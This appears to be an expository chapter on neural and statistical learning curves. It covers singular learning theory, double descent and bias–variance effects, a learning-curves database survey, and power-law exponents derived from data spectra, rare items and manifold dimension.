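Singular learning theory, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, replaces the quadratic bowl with a more general description of the loss near its minimum. It applies to Bayesian learning, which does not pick a single set of weights. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over all settings of the weights, gives more weight to those that make the training data more probable, and averages their predictions. For large n, the mean excess loss is

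λ/n

where λ is the learning coefficient, also known as the real log canonical threshold or RLCT. It describes how fast the set of good weights shrinks as the standard rises. The volume of weights with an excess loss below ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ.

For a single weight w with an excess loss of w², the excess loss is below ε when w is within √ε of zero, so λ = 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴ instead, w must be within ε^(1/4) of zero, so λ = 1/4. When ε falls by a factor of 10,000, the first range shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by only a factor of 10.

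The link to the excess loss comes from comparing how probable different weights make the data. Weights with an excess loss of K(w) make n examples less probable than the best weights do, by a factor of about e^(−nK(w)). Averaged over all weights, this factor is proportional to n^−1/2 for w² and to n^−1/4 for w⁴, or n^−λ in general. The learner's excess loss on the next example is the amount by which the logarithm of this average falls when n increases by one:

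λ log(n + 1) − λ log n ≈ λ/n

With p weights and an ordinary quadratic minimum, λ = p/2, which gives a learning curve of p/(2n). Replacing w² with w⁴ halves a weight's contribution to λ but doesn't change the exponent of n. A singular minimum therefore lowers the learning curve but cannot explain a shallow slope in the limit of large n.

The coefficient λ may not give the right excess loss for a network trained to a single minimum. Suppose a model estimates an average as w³, the true average is 0 and the measurements have variance 1. The excess loss is w⁶/2, so H is zero at the best weight and λ = 1/6. Training sets w³ to the mean of the n measurements, as it would if the model estimated the average directly, so the excess loss is 1/(2n). Bayesian learning with a smooth prior on w gives 1/(6n), because such a prior strongly favours averages near zero.

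### How much data the singular limit needs

In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (SLT is singular learning theory), Dmitry Vaintrob argues that real networks never have enough data for λ to matter. The example is a network with one input, 128 S-shaped hidden units and 256 weights that must learn to output zero. Its output is a sum of increasingly wiggly curves, called Hermite modes, whose sizes fall very quickly. A mode whose squared size is well below 1/n has no noticeable effect on n examples. At any realistic data size, only a few modes matter, so the measured coefficient, λ̂, is far below its limit. In a sampling experiment, λ̂ grew roughly as the square of log n. Vaintrob put the limit at 64 and concluded that reaching it would take an astronomical number of examples.

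The value of 64 was wrong. A commenter pointed this out in the replies to *Learning zero*, and Watanabe wrote to Vaintrob with the same correction. Vaintrob accepted it but said the main argument still held.

A rough calculation supports both the correction and the argument. Suppose all 128 incoming weights are smaller than δ. The output's terms in x, x³, x⁵ and so on then have sizes of about δ, δ³, δ⁵ and so on. To keep the loss below ε, the hidden units' contributions to every term larger than √ε must cancel. The volume of weights that achieve this is largest when there are 11 such terms and δ = ε^(1/46), which gives λ ≈ 5.7 instead of 64. But the calculation holds only if δ is small. With n examples, the relevant ε is about 1/n, so δ is about n^(−1/46). At a trillion examples δ is still 0.55, and it reaches 0.1 only at 10⁴⁶ examples.

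The commenter also objected that the argument depends on λ growing with the width of the network. In a two-layer linear network with one input, the weights affect the output only through a single sum of products, so λ is 1/2 at any width. Vaintrob agreed that linear networks have a low λ, as do networks whose hidden units have a Taylor series with most powers of the input missing.

Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues more generally that the limit is mathematically correct, but in the worst case requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of weights, or with some power of it. The limit also requires the loss with unlimited data to be exactly singular, and even a tiny imperfection can prevent that. For example, if the excess loss is w⁴ + 0.0001w², the two terms are equal at w = 0.01, where each is 10⁻⁸. With many more than 100 million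 examples, the second term dominates and λ is 1/2, as for any ordinary weight. With far fewer, the model behaves as if λ were 1/4. A nearly singular loss can therefore look singular at every practical data size, even though it does not in the strict limit.

Vaintrob doubts that this fix works for large networks, and gives the example of approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. Singular learning theory makes a useful prediction if many of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, the singular values decline smoothly, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^−0.3 to i^−0.5. The thousandth is therefore still 3% to 13% of the first, and there is no clear gap between small values and large ones. Vaintrob reports that treating the small ones as zero fails to predict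 even the right power law for the Bayesian result.

Defenders of the theory reply that statisticians often apply large-n formulas successfully to moderate samples, and that only experiments can show where this formula works. One commenter on *Learning zero* also distinguishes two idealisations. The theory describes the loss averaged over all possible data, which is a well-defined surface at any n, and it assumes that n is large enough for λ to dominate. Vaintrob's examples mainly challenge the assumption about n. Vaintrob still considers λ̂ a useful measurement, as long as nobody equates it with the limiting λ.

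If λ̂ grows as the square of log n, the Bayesian excess loss is proportional to (log n)²/n, and its local slope is −1 + 2/ln n. The slope is −0.86 at a million examples and −0.90 at a billion. The missing modes make the curve only slightly shallower than 1/n because their sizes fall so fast that each new one requires many times more data.

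## When the variance grows with the data

The 1/n law holds only when there are many more examples than weights, but large networks often have more weights than examples. Extra data can then make a model's predictions less reliable by increasing their variance, which is how much they change from one training set to another. This variance is different from the p/(2n²) variance of the excess loss.

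### Linear regression with fewer examples than weights

The effect is easiest to calculate in linear regression. Suppose a model has one weight for each of p independent, normally distributed inputs with variance 1, and the answers contain noise of variance σ². If the number of training examples, n, is less than p, infinitely many settings of the weights fit every example exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squares (*High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, 2023). If n is greater than p, a single setting fits best, and it no longer fits all the noise.

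The boundary, n = p, is the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit every example. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the excess squared error on both sides of it for any finite n and p. The part due to noise is

σ²n/(p − n − 1) for n below p − 1

σ²p/(n − p − 1) for n above p + 1

Between these ranges the mean is infinite. Any one training set still gives a finite error, but a few rare ones give enormous errors.

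When n is much smaller than p, the first formula is roughly σ²n/p, so doubling the data doubles the variance. Each example's input is a vector of p numbers with a squared length of about p. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the model can fit each example almost separately. Fitting noise of size σ in one example produces a weight change with a squared length of about σ²/p, and the squared lengths of n such changes add up to about σ²n/p.

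Near the threshold, a new input vector lies almost entirely in directions that the earlier inputs already cover. The squared length of the new part averages p − n. To fit the new example without changing its fit to the earlier ones, the model can adjust its weights only along this short part, so it has to change them a lot. Nakkiran (2019) uses this argument in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* to estimate the effect of one more example. With p = 100 and σ² = 1, the exact formula implies that the first example adds 0.01 to the variance and the 91st adds 1.4. Beyond the threshold, the model has no unused directions, and further examples average out the noise.

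### Why the total can rise, plunge or follow 1/n

More data also determine more of the true weights. Let S be the sum of their squares. With n examples, the model learns the weights along n of the p directions and leaves the rest at zero, which causes a mean error of S(1 − n/p). Of this, S(1 − n/p)² is squared bias. The rest, S(n/p)(1 − n/p), is variance, because different training sets leave out different directions. (If every training set had the same inputs, all of it would count as bias.)

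With p = 100, σ² = 1 and S = 4, the parts add up as follows:

| Examples | Squared bias | Variance from inputs | Variance from noise | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 3.71 |
| 20 | 2.56 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 3.45 |
| 40 | 1.44 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 3.08 |
| 80 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 240 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 480 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 960 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

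Below the threshold, each example reduces the error due to missing directions by S/p, or 0.04. It also adds error due to noise, about 0.01 at first and more with each further example. The two effects balance at about 49 examples, after which the total error rises. If the signal is weaker, with S no larger than σ², more data make the model worse from the first example. A strong signal narrows the harmful range. In Nakkiran's own example, which has 1,000 weights and a signal 100 times as large as the noise, the error falls until about 900 examples.

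The slope therefore depends on the range of data sizes. Between 10 and 40 examples, the total falls with an average slope of −0.13, which could be mistaken for a slow power law. Between 40 and 80 it rises. From 120 to 240 it falls by a factor of 7.3, a slope of −2.9. Beyond the threshold, the local slope is −n/(n − p − 1), which is about −2 at two examples per weight and −1.1 at ten, so the total returns only gradually to halving with each doubling of the data.

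A model that cannot represent the true answer can have a peak even on clean data. Belkin and colleagues also let the true answer depend on inputs that the model leaves out, and these act exactly like extra noise. If the squared weights on those inputs add up to 1, the effective noise variance in the example rises from 1 to 2, and the values in the noise column double.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that this exact calculation uses a deliberately special case. When inputs are equally scaled, the result depends only on the total size of the true weights, not their direction. Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, so the order in which a model learns those directions also matters.

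### How a penalty or early stopping removes the peak

At the threshold, the noise increases error most along directions in which the training inputs barely vary. Fitting a small error there takes a large change in the weights, which causes large errors on new inputs that vary by a typical amount in those directions. Ridge regression discourages such changes by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

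In the example above, the best penalty reduces the excess from 5.0 to about 1.9 at 80 examples, and from 5.3 to about 1.3 at 120. With this penalty, the total falls at every step. Its slope from 120 to 240 examples is about −1.2 instead of −2.9, so the penalty removes most of the steep descent as well as the peak.

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proves that with equally scaled, normally distributed inputs, ridge regression with the best penalty never gets worse on average as data are added. The paper also constructs a counterexample where it does get worse, using inputs that are not normally distributed and noise whose size depends on the input. For normally distributed inputs of unequal scale, the proof requires a penalty adapted to the inputs' covariance, which can be estimated from unlabelled data. The paper conjectures but does not prove that the ordinary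 penalty is also enough in that case.

Early stopping works in a similar way. Gradient descent first fits the directions in which the inputs vary most. If the weights start at zero and training stops early, the weights along the weak directions are still close to zero and have fit little noise. Early stopping helps little when data are plentiful, but near the threshold it can remove most of the excess loss.

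### Variance between training runs

Two networks can disagree even if they train on the same examples, because they usually start from different random weights and process the examples in a different order. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, split the variance accordingly:

total variance = variance due to the training set + variance due to the training run

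The part of the variance due to the training set is the variance between sets after averaging the predictions of many runs on each set. The part due to the run is the variance between runs on the same set, averaged over sets.

In linear regression, gradient descent never changes the weights along directions that are missing from the training inputs, so random starting values in those directions remain after training. If the squared starting weights add up to T on average, they add T(1 − n/p) to the variance. This contribution shrinks as the data grow and disappears at n = p, where noise increases the error most. When n < p, the order of the examples makes no difference as long as training continues until the model fits them all. In a deep network, both the starting weights and the order can change which minimum training reaches.

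An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. Averaging ten independent runs on the same data cuts the variance due to the run to a tenth but leaves the variance due to the training set unchanged. To reduce that variance too, the networks have to train on different examples. Averaging runs on the same data would not help linear regression that starts from zero, since every run gives the same weights.

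Neal and colleagues trained 100 networks with one hidden layer at each of several widths, on CIFAR-10 photographs and on images of house numbers. In narrow networks, much of the variance came from randomness in training. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the data, this variance fell with width, while the variance due to the choice of training set rose slowly and then levelled off. The total was therefore lowest in the widest networks, where most of it came from the choice of training set. The experiment didn't separate the starting weights from other randomness in training, so it doesn't show how much the order of the examples matters.

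Variance due to the run can also look like irreducible loss. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) analyses a two-layer linear network whose first layer stays at its random starting weights. With very many examples and almost no penalty, the choice of examples no longer matters, but the random first layer still causes variance. If the network has h hidden units and d inputs, with h below d, this variance is a fraction (h/d)(1 − h/d) of the signal. It peaks at a quarter of the signal, when h is half of d. More data would not remove this variance, but an ensemble or a wider network would.

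### Bias and variance in image classifiers

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-34, a deep image classifier, on separate halves of the CIFAR-10 training set and compared the predictions. As they widened the network, the bias fell steadily, while the variance rose and then fell. The bias was much larger, so the total squared error fell throughout. Randomising 10% or 20% of the labels raised the variance enough to produce a peak in the total error. With cross-entropy loss, variance had more influence, and the total rose with width before it fell, even with the original labels.

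Yang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with smaller training sets. Both bias and variance were higher with 10,000 images than with 25,000, and higher still with 2,500. More data therefore reduced the variance in these networks, whereas it increases the variance in unpenalised linear regression below the threshold. One likely reason is that the networks were trained with weight decay, which shrinks the weights much as a ridge penalty does. When the weight decay was reduced to a fifth of its strength, the variance rose. However, three training set sizes are too few to measure an exponent and could easily miss a narrow peak.

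Neal and colleagues go further and state that a smaller dataset can only increase the variance. Linear regression is a counterexample. In the table above, the two kinds of variance add up to 0.5 with 10 examples and 4.9 with 80.

### When more data hurt deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the same peak in deep networks. "Double descent" usually means that the test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as a network gets larger, but the same pattern can appear when the network stays the same size and the training set grows. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back about three decades, to work by Manfred Opper.

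A deep network's interpolation threshold depends on the training procedure and the data as well as the number of weights. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined a network's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which its training procedure reaches almost zero training error. Longer training raises this number, while wrong labels and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) lower it. The researchers expected unusual behaviour wherever the number of training examples was close to the effective model complexity.

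In one experiment, they trained transformers of various sizes to translate German into English. For some sizes, the test loss was higher with 18,000 examples than with 4,000. In another, they trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels, and found a range of widths at which four times as much data brought no improvement. On a learning curve, this would appear as a plateau. Much smaller and much larger networks did improve.

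Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to two effects of a larger training set. More data lowers the test error at most network sizes, but it also moves the peak towards larger networks, because fitting more examples takes a larger network. A network that was past the peak can therefore end up on it. The error falls, stays level or rises depending on which effect is stronger.

In these experiments, Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks to completion, mostly without weight decay or similar safeguards. When they stopped training at the best moment, they found no case in which more data hurt, although error still peaked at an intermediate network size in one experiment. Ensembles helped a great deal near the threshold, which suggests that much of the variance there came from the training run. The peaks were strongest with wrong labels, but the researchers consider wrong labels a stand-in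 for any pattern the network cannot represent. This is consistent with the effect of missing inputs in linear regression.

Later studies found such peaks in some settings but not others. *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2024) studied autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their inputs. As the training set grew, the test loss sometimes rose and fell, and in some cases showed a full double descent. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) varied network size and concluded that whether a peak appears depends on how complex the network is relative to the task. In *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026), networks with 2 to 10,000 hidden units trained on handwritten digits showed only part of the pattern. Once the training error was negligible, the test error fell steadily with width, and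 fell faster with larger training sets.

Studies of large language models have generally not found double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping and stochastic gradient descent may prevent it. A model that reads most of its text only once or a few times also does not come close to fitting every word exactly, so by the definition of effective model complexity it never reaches the threshold. Growing variance is therefore unlikely to explain the shallow curves of language models.

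### The Learning Curves Database

The largest survey of irregular learning curves is the Learning Curves Database 1.1 (*LCDB 1.1*), published in 2025. Yan, Mohr and Viering trained 32 kinds of classifier on 265 datasets, most of them small tables. The training sets started at 16 examples and grew by about 9% at a time, with 25 repeats at each size. The team called a curve ill-behaved if its error rose significantly anywhere, or if the gain per example grew instead of shrinking.

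About 15% of the curves were ill-behaved. The error rose at some point in 9.6% of them, 12.3% were not convex, and some had both problems. In an earlier version of the database, with a quarter as many data sizes, about 8% were ill-behaved. Yan and colleagues also counted peaks, where the error rises and then recovers, and dips, where the error at the largest data size is still higher than at some smaller size.

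| Classifier | Ill-behaved | Peaks | Dips |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet (neural network for tables) | 74.3% | 42.3% | 4.2% |
| Support vector machine with sigmoid kernel | 58.1% | 7.9% | 46.4% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% | 24.5% | 7.2% |
| Plain neural network | 27.9% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0% | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| RealMLP (neural network for tables) | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 3.0% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
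| CatBoost (ensemble of decision trees) | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Linear discriminant analysis uses the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, and its error peaks, as the theory predicts, when there are about as many examples as inputs. With unscaled inputs, the ridge classifier's error peaked on 10.6% of datasets, but on only 1.9% when the team rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1. This is probably because a fixed penalty has more effect on small inputs, which need larger weights.

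The peaks of the plain neural network have a different cause. They occurred at the same few training-set sizes on many datasets, whereas an interpolation threshold would vary with the task. Yan and colleagues traced them to the software, which divides the examples into batches and puts any remainder in a smaller last batch. With batches of 200, for example, a training set of 1,001 ends with a batch of one, and a step based on a single example can disrupt training. When the team standardised the inputs to the same mean and variance, the share of datasets with peaks fell from 8.3% to 3.0%.

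Plain networks also had some sudden drops in error. These more likely came from difficulties in training than from hidden units specialising, because scaling the inputs consistently removed them. TabNet's irregularities were also mostly sudden drops, at small data sizes. Yan and colleagues suspect that its default settings suit only large datasets. RealMLP, also a neural network, was nearly always well-behaved, although its designers had tuned it on some of the same datasets.

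The percentages count how often an irregularity was statistically significant, however small it was. A dummy classifier that always predicts the most common class was ill-behaved on 60% of datasets, although it learns almost nothing. The classifiers also ran with default settings, so careful tuning might remove many of the irregularities.

A bump in a neural network's learning curve can come from the interpolation threshold or from a fault in training, and the training error helps distinguish the two. If the network fits every example before the bump but not after it, the threshold is the likely cause, and stronger weight decay or earlier stopping should flatten the bump. A bump that moves when the batch size changes comes from a fault in the training procedure.

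## Why many weak patterns in the data slow the curve

Many measured learning curves fall more slowly than 1/n across several orders of magnitude of data size. Growing variance raises a curve only over a limited range of sizes, so a likelier cause is that the data contain a great many patterns of very unequal strength. As the training set grows, weaker and weaker patterns become learnable, much as hidden units specialise one after another, so the network always has more to estimate.

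### How the effective dimension grows

Linear regression is again the simplest case. In the previous section's example, the inputs varied equally in every direction. Here they vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so that the i-th largest variance is i^−a, with a greater than 1. The curvature of the loss along each direction is proportional to the variance in that direction.

For each direction, the model can either estimate the weight or leave it at zero. Estimating it adds about σ²/n to the mean excess squared error, whatever the curvature, as in the 1/n law. Leaving it at zero adds the input variance times the square of the true weight. If every true weight is 1, leaving out direction i costs i^−a, so estimating it pays only if i^−a is larger than σ²/n. The number of directions that meet this condition is

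m = (n/σ²)^(1/a)

The effective dimension m is the number of directions that the available data can determine. Because m grows as n^(1/a), the variance, σ²m/n, falls as n^−(1−1/a).

With a = 2, doubling the data raises the number of usable directions by 41%, so the variance falls by 29% instead of 50%, and β is 0.5. With a = 1.25, the curvatures fall more slowly, so many more directions lie just below the limit. Doubling the data raises the number of usable directions by 74%, the variance falls by only 13%, and β is 0.2.

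The directions that the model leaves out cause bias. For a = 2 and σ² = 1, the two parts are roughly:

| Examples | Directions estimated | Variance | Squared bias | Total excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.195 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.099 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 6,400 | 80 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.025 |

Halving either part takes four times as much data. If the model had only 10,000 weights, it would run out of new directions at about 100 million examples, and the 1/n law would apply from then on.

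Real training rarely makes such a clear choice between estimating a weight and ignoring it. Ridge regression with a penalty of strength ρ learns a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of the weight along a direction with input variance λ. Statisticians usually define the effective dimension as the sum of these fractions, which also grows as n^(1/a) if ρ shrinks as 1/n. Early stopping has a similar effect. (An eigenvalue cut-off of 1/n can produce the same slope as an artefact of a calculation, but here noise really does hide the weaker directions.)

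### When bias dominates and when variance does

Bias and variance fall at the same rate in the table only because all the true weights are equal. Suppose instead that leaving out direction i adds i^−b to the squared bias. If the model estimates every direction whose input variance exceeds 1/n, the squared bias falls as n^−(b−1)/a, while the variance still falls as n^−(1−1/a). At large n, the part with the smaller exponent makes up most of the error. This is the squared bias if b is less than a, which means that the weak directions have relatively large weights. With a = 2 and b = 1.5, for example, the squared bias falls with an exponent of 0.25 and the variance with an exponent of 0.5. If the model kept more directions, it could make both fall with an exponent of 1 − 1/b, or about 0.33.

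The curve's slope also depends on the amount of noise. Without noise, leaving out a direction the model can determine has no benefit. The model can learn roughly n directions from n examples, and the rest contribute excess error of order n^−(b−1). If b = 2, the exponent is 1, compared with 0.5 when noise limits the model. With a little noise, say σ² = 0.001, the curve follows the noiseless slope up to about 1,000 examples, then becomes shallower as variance joins bias as a significant source of error.

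In *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (2021), Cui, Loureiro and colleagues worked out these regimes for kernel ridge regression, which is ridge regression on a fixed and possibly infinite set of features. They found the same change from noiseless to noisy exponents as the data grow, including on real datasets. *Error Scaling Laws for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (2022) reports a similar bend in the learning curves of classifiers with fixed features, including one trained on the MNIST digits. A power law fitted before the bend would overestimate the improvement after it.

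The exponents for noisy data also hold only with a suitable penalty or stopping time. A model that fits n noisy answers exactly uses about n directions, so m/n stays roughly constant and the variance due to noise does not fall as n grows.

### Hutter's model of rare items

The same exponent arises in a model with no weights. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest learner whose error could fall as n^−β for values of β other than 0.5 and 1. The data are a sequence of items, such as words, each with a fixed label. The learner memorises the label of every item it sees and makes an error on every new one.

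If item i appears with frequency θᵢ, the chance that it is missing from n examples is (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ. The chance that it is missing and then comes up next is θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ, so the mean error is

E(n) = Σᵢ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

Each term falls exponentially, but the terms for rare items start to fall much later than those for common ones. In many kinds of data, frequencies follow a power law known as Zipf's law, so let θᵢ be proportional to i^−(1+α). After n examples, the learner has probably seen the items with frequencies well above 1/n and missed those well below it. The boundary is at about i = n^(1/(1+α)). Adding up the frequencies of all the rarer items gives an error of order

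n^−β, with β = α/(1 + α)

If we write a for 1 + α, the exponent α/(1 + α) becomes 1 − 1/a, which is the exponent from regression. In both cases, a model learns about n^(1/a) patterns from n examples, and the error comes from the patterns it has not learned.

For a worked example with α = 1, let the frequencies be 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, or 1/(i(i + 1)) in general. They add up to 1 and fall as i^−2. Replacing the sum by an integral, and writing u for 1/i, gives

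E(n) ≈ ∫ e^(−nu²) du ≈ 0.886/√n

with u running from 0 to 1. After 100 examples, the learner has met about 17 different items and makes errors on 8.9% of new examples. After 400, it has met about 34 and makes errors on 4.4%. With α = 0.1, β is only 0.09, and doubling the data removes just 6% of the error.

Such slow curves require heavy-tailed frequencies. With only m equally common items, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−n/m). If the frequencies fall exponentially with i, the error falls as 1/n.

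Noisy labels do not change the exponent either. With noise, the learner has to average the labels it has seen for each item. Hutter shows that with squared error this adds a loss proportional to the number of different items seen divided by n. This is the variance formula from regression, with the number of different items seen as the effective dimension.

Hutter conjectures that exponents other than 0.5 and 1 require data of unlimited complexity. Over a limited range, data of finite complexity can also produce them, as his test on text shows. In the first 20,469 words of a book, more than half of the different words appeared only once, and the frequency of the i-th most common word was roughly proportional to 1/i. The learning curve was close to a power law at moderate n, then fell faster because the list of words was finite. The formula for β could not have predicted the curve's slope,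 because α is about 0 for these words, and the formula then predicts no improvement.

### The variance of the error no longer has twice the exponent

Under the 1/n law, the mean excess loss falls as 1/n and its variance across training sets falls as 1/n², so the variance's exponent is twice the mean's. This relation doesn't hold in Hutter's model, where the learner is either right or wrong on a single new example, which makes the result very noisy. In the worked example, the error after 100 examples has a mean of 0.089 and a standard deviation of 0.28, so measuring the mean to within 10% would take about 1,000 repetitions.

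Averaging the errors over the whole sequence removes most of this noise. The mean of this average still falls as n^−β, but Hutter finds that its variance falls as n^−(1+β). With α = 1, β is 0.5, so the mean falls as n^−0.5 and the standard deviation falls faster, as n^−0.75. The standard deviation therefore shrinks relative to the mean, and beyond about 500 examples a single run gives a very smooth curve.

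A learner scored on a very large test set has the same variance exponent. Its error is the total frequency of the items it has missed, and most of the variation between training sets comes from the roughly n^(1/a) items with frequencies near 1/n. Each adds about 1/n² to the variance, so the total is n^(1/a−2), or n^−(1+β). In regression, the part of the excess due to noise is a sum of m squared errors, which gives the same result. The exponent 1 + β matches the doubling rule, 2β, only when β is 1. On a log-log plot, the results from different training sets should form a band that narrows as n grows, whereas under the 1/n law the band's width would be constant.

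### Variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling

Bahri and colleagues group learning curves by whether the network has more examples or more weights. Scaling with data is variance-limited when a network has far more examples than weights. Its predictions are then close to those it would make with unlimited data, so the 1/n law applies. Scaling is resolution-limited when a network has far more weights than examples, so the number of examples limits how much detail it can learn. The exponent then depends on the data and is usually between 0 and 1.

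Bahri and colleagues tested the first case by training networks with about 1,000 weights on much larger sets of small images, averaging over 20 random training sets at each size. They measured exponents close to 1 across several image datasets, with fully connected and convolutional networks, and with both squared error and cross-entropy. They believe this was the first demonstration of the 1/n law for deep networks on realistic data. Small networks approach a higher irreducible loss than large ones, so the steep slope doesn't make them a better choice.

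For the second case, they trained a large image classifier, Wide ResNet-28-10, on increasing amounts of data. The exponents now differed between datasets. Adding random noise to the images changed the exponent strongly. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones changed the loss but had no visible effect on the exponent, so the structure of the images seems to affect the exponent more than the number of classes does. The exponent increased with network width up to a certain width, then stayed the same. Depth made less difference.

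The resolution-limited exponent can be calculated exactly for linear models with fixed features and noiseless answers. If the input variances fall as i^−a and the true weights are equally large on average, the excess falls as n^−(a−1). This is the noiseless exponent from regression, and it matched experiments with random features of MNIST digits.

A learning curve is resolution-limited while the effective dimension is still growing, and variance-limited once it stops. The name "variance-limited" can mislead, because a resolution-limited curve also contains variance when the answers are noisy. As the training set grows, a network can pass from the resolution-limited regime to the variance-limited one, and its curve then becomes steeper.

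### The dimension of the data

A spectrum with a power-law tail describes the data but doesn't explain the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, relate the exponent to the number of ways the data can vary. A photograph may have a million pixels, but realistic photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. If d numbers can describe the differences that matter for the task, the data lie on a d-dimensional surface, called a manifold.

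Their argument concerns the number of weights, N, when data are unlimited. Suppose that a network divides the manifold into N small cubes with sides of length s and fits a simple function in each. Since N is about s^−d, the side length is N^−1/d. If the fit in each cube is a constant, its error is of order s. If the fit is linear, it also captures the slope of the true function, and the error is only of order s². Networks of rectified linear units compute functions made of linear pieces, so their squared error is of order s⁴, which gives

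excess loss ∝ N^−4/d

Cross-entropy behaves the same way because it is quadratic near its minimum. The exponent is 0.5 when the data have d = 8 dimensions and 0.1 when d = 40. The loss falls more slowly with high-dimensional data because halving the side length of the cubes takes 2^d times as many weights.

A similar argument applies to the number of examples. With n examples spread over the manifold, the distance from a new input to the nearest example scales as n^(−1/d). If the network fits every example exactly and varies smoothly in between, its error depends on this distance. Bahri and colleagues prove only that the loss falls at least as fast as n^(−1/d), but they expect an exponent of about 4/d when the network is a good piecewise linear approximation. For d below 4, the loss would then fall faster than the 1/n law predicts.

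This estimate assumes noiseless answers. With noise, each cube must also contain enough examples to average the noise out. The variance is then of order 1/(ns^d), and the best side length balances it against s⁴, which gives an exponent of 4/(4 + d), or 0.33 instead of 0.5 when d is 8. Sharma and Kaplan concentrated on model size because scaling with data may involve such a balance between bias and variance, but they note that measured exponents for data are often close to those for model size and usually slightly larger.

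This argument is closely linked to the spectral one. On a d-dimensional surface, there are roughly f^d different wave patterns with up to f oscillations in each direction. A smooth model responds weakly to rapid oscillations, so its curvatures shrink as f grows. But when d is large, very many patterns have nearly the same f, so the curvatures fall slowly when ordered from largest to smallest. Bahri and colleagues use a classical bound of this kind, in which the i-th curvature falls at least as fast as i^−(1+t/d) for features with t continuous derivatives.

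### Where tests of the dimension argument disagree

The predictions work best on artificial tasks. Sharma and Kaplan trained student networks to imitate random teacher networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and the exponents for model size were close to 4/d. They also built a teacher by adding the outputs of two smaller ones, with three and six inputs. The exponent matched a dimension of six, not nine, because the student can learn the two parts separately. Replacing squared error with the p-th power of the error changed the exponent to 2p/d. They had predicted both results. Bahri and colleagues varied the number of training examples, for teachers with 2 to 9 inputs, and found data exponents close to 4/d.

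For real data, d has to be measured. Sharma and Kaplan estimated it from the activity of a trained network's last hidden layer, using the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a fraction 2^−d of the points, which is 12.5% in three dimensions but only 0.1% in ten. The method is fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions, but above that it usually underestimates d.

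Small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 matched the prediction for model size well. The trends on images of digits, clothing and house numbers were less clear. Bahri and colleagues found no clear relation between the exponent for data size and the measured dimension on standard image datasets.

The implied and measured dimensions differed most for language. A model-size exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but the measured dimension of a small GPT-2 model was above 90. Sharma and Kaplan regard 4/d as a lower limit for the exponent, because a task with special structure can be easier than its dimension suggests. The result is consistent with that limit, but this is a weak test because a dimension of 90 would allow any exponent above 0.044. Within a single passage of text, the measured dimension was about 7, which suggests that one number may not describe the structure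 of language.

### Networks that learn their own features

The spectral calculations assume that the features are fixed before training. This is accurate in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the weights barely move, but ordinary networks change their features as they learn. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) calculates when feature learning changes the exponent.

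Most of Bordelon and colleagues' results concern training time, t, for a network that sees fresh examples at every step. If the loss falls as t^−q with fixed features, a task is hard when q is less than 1. Fitting a hard task exactly with the initial features would take weights whose squares add up to infinity. They allowed the features to change by adding a second trainable layer to a linear model.

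In this model, the features grow along with the weights that use them, and larger features speed up training. On an easy task the weights settle at a finite size, so the speed-up is only a constant factor and the exponent stays at q. On a hard task the weights keep growing, and so does the speed. If the loss falls as t^−χ, the speed of learning grows as t^(1−χ), and t steps achieve as much as t^(2−χ) steps with fixed features. The loss must therefore fall as t^−q(2−χ). Setting the two exponents equal gives

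χ = q(2 − χ), so χ = 2q/(1 + q)

An exponent of 0.3 rises to 0.46, and very small exponents nearly double.

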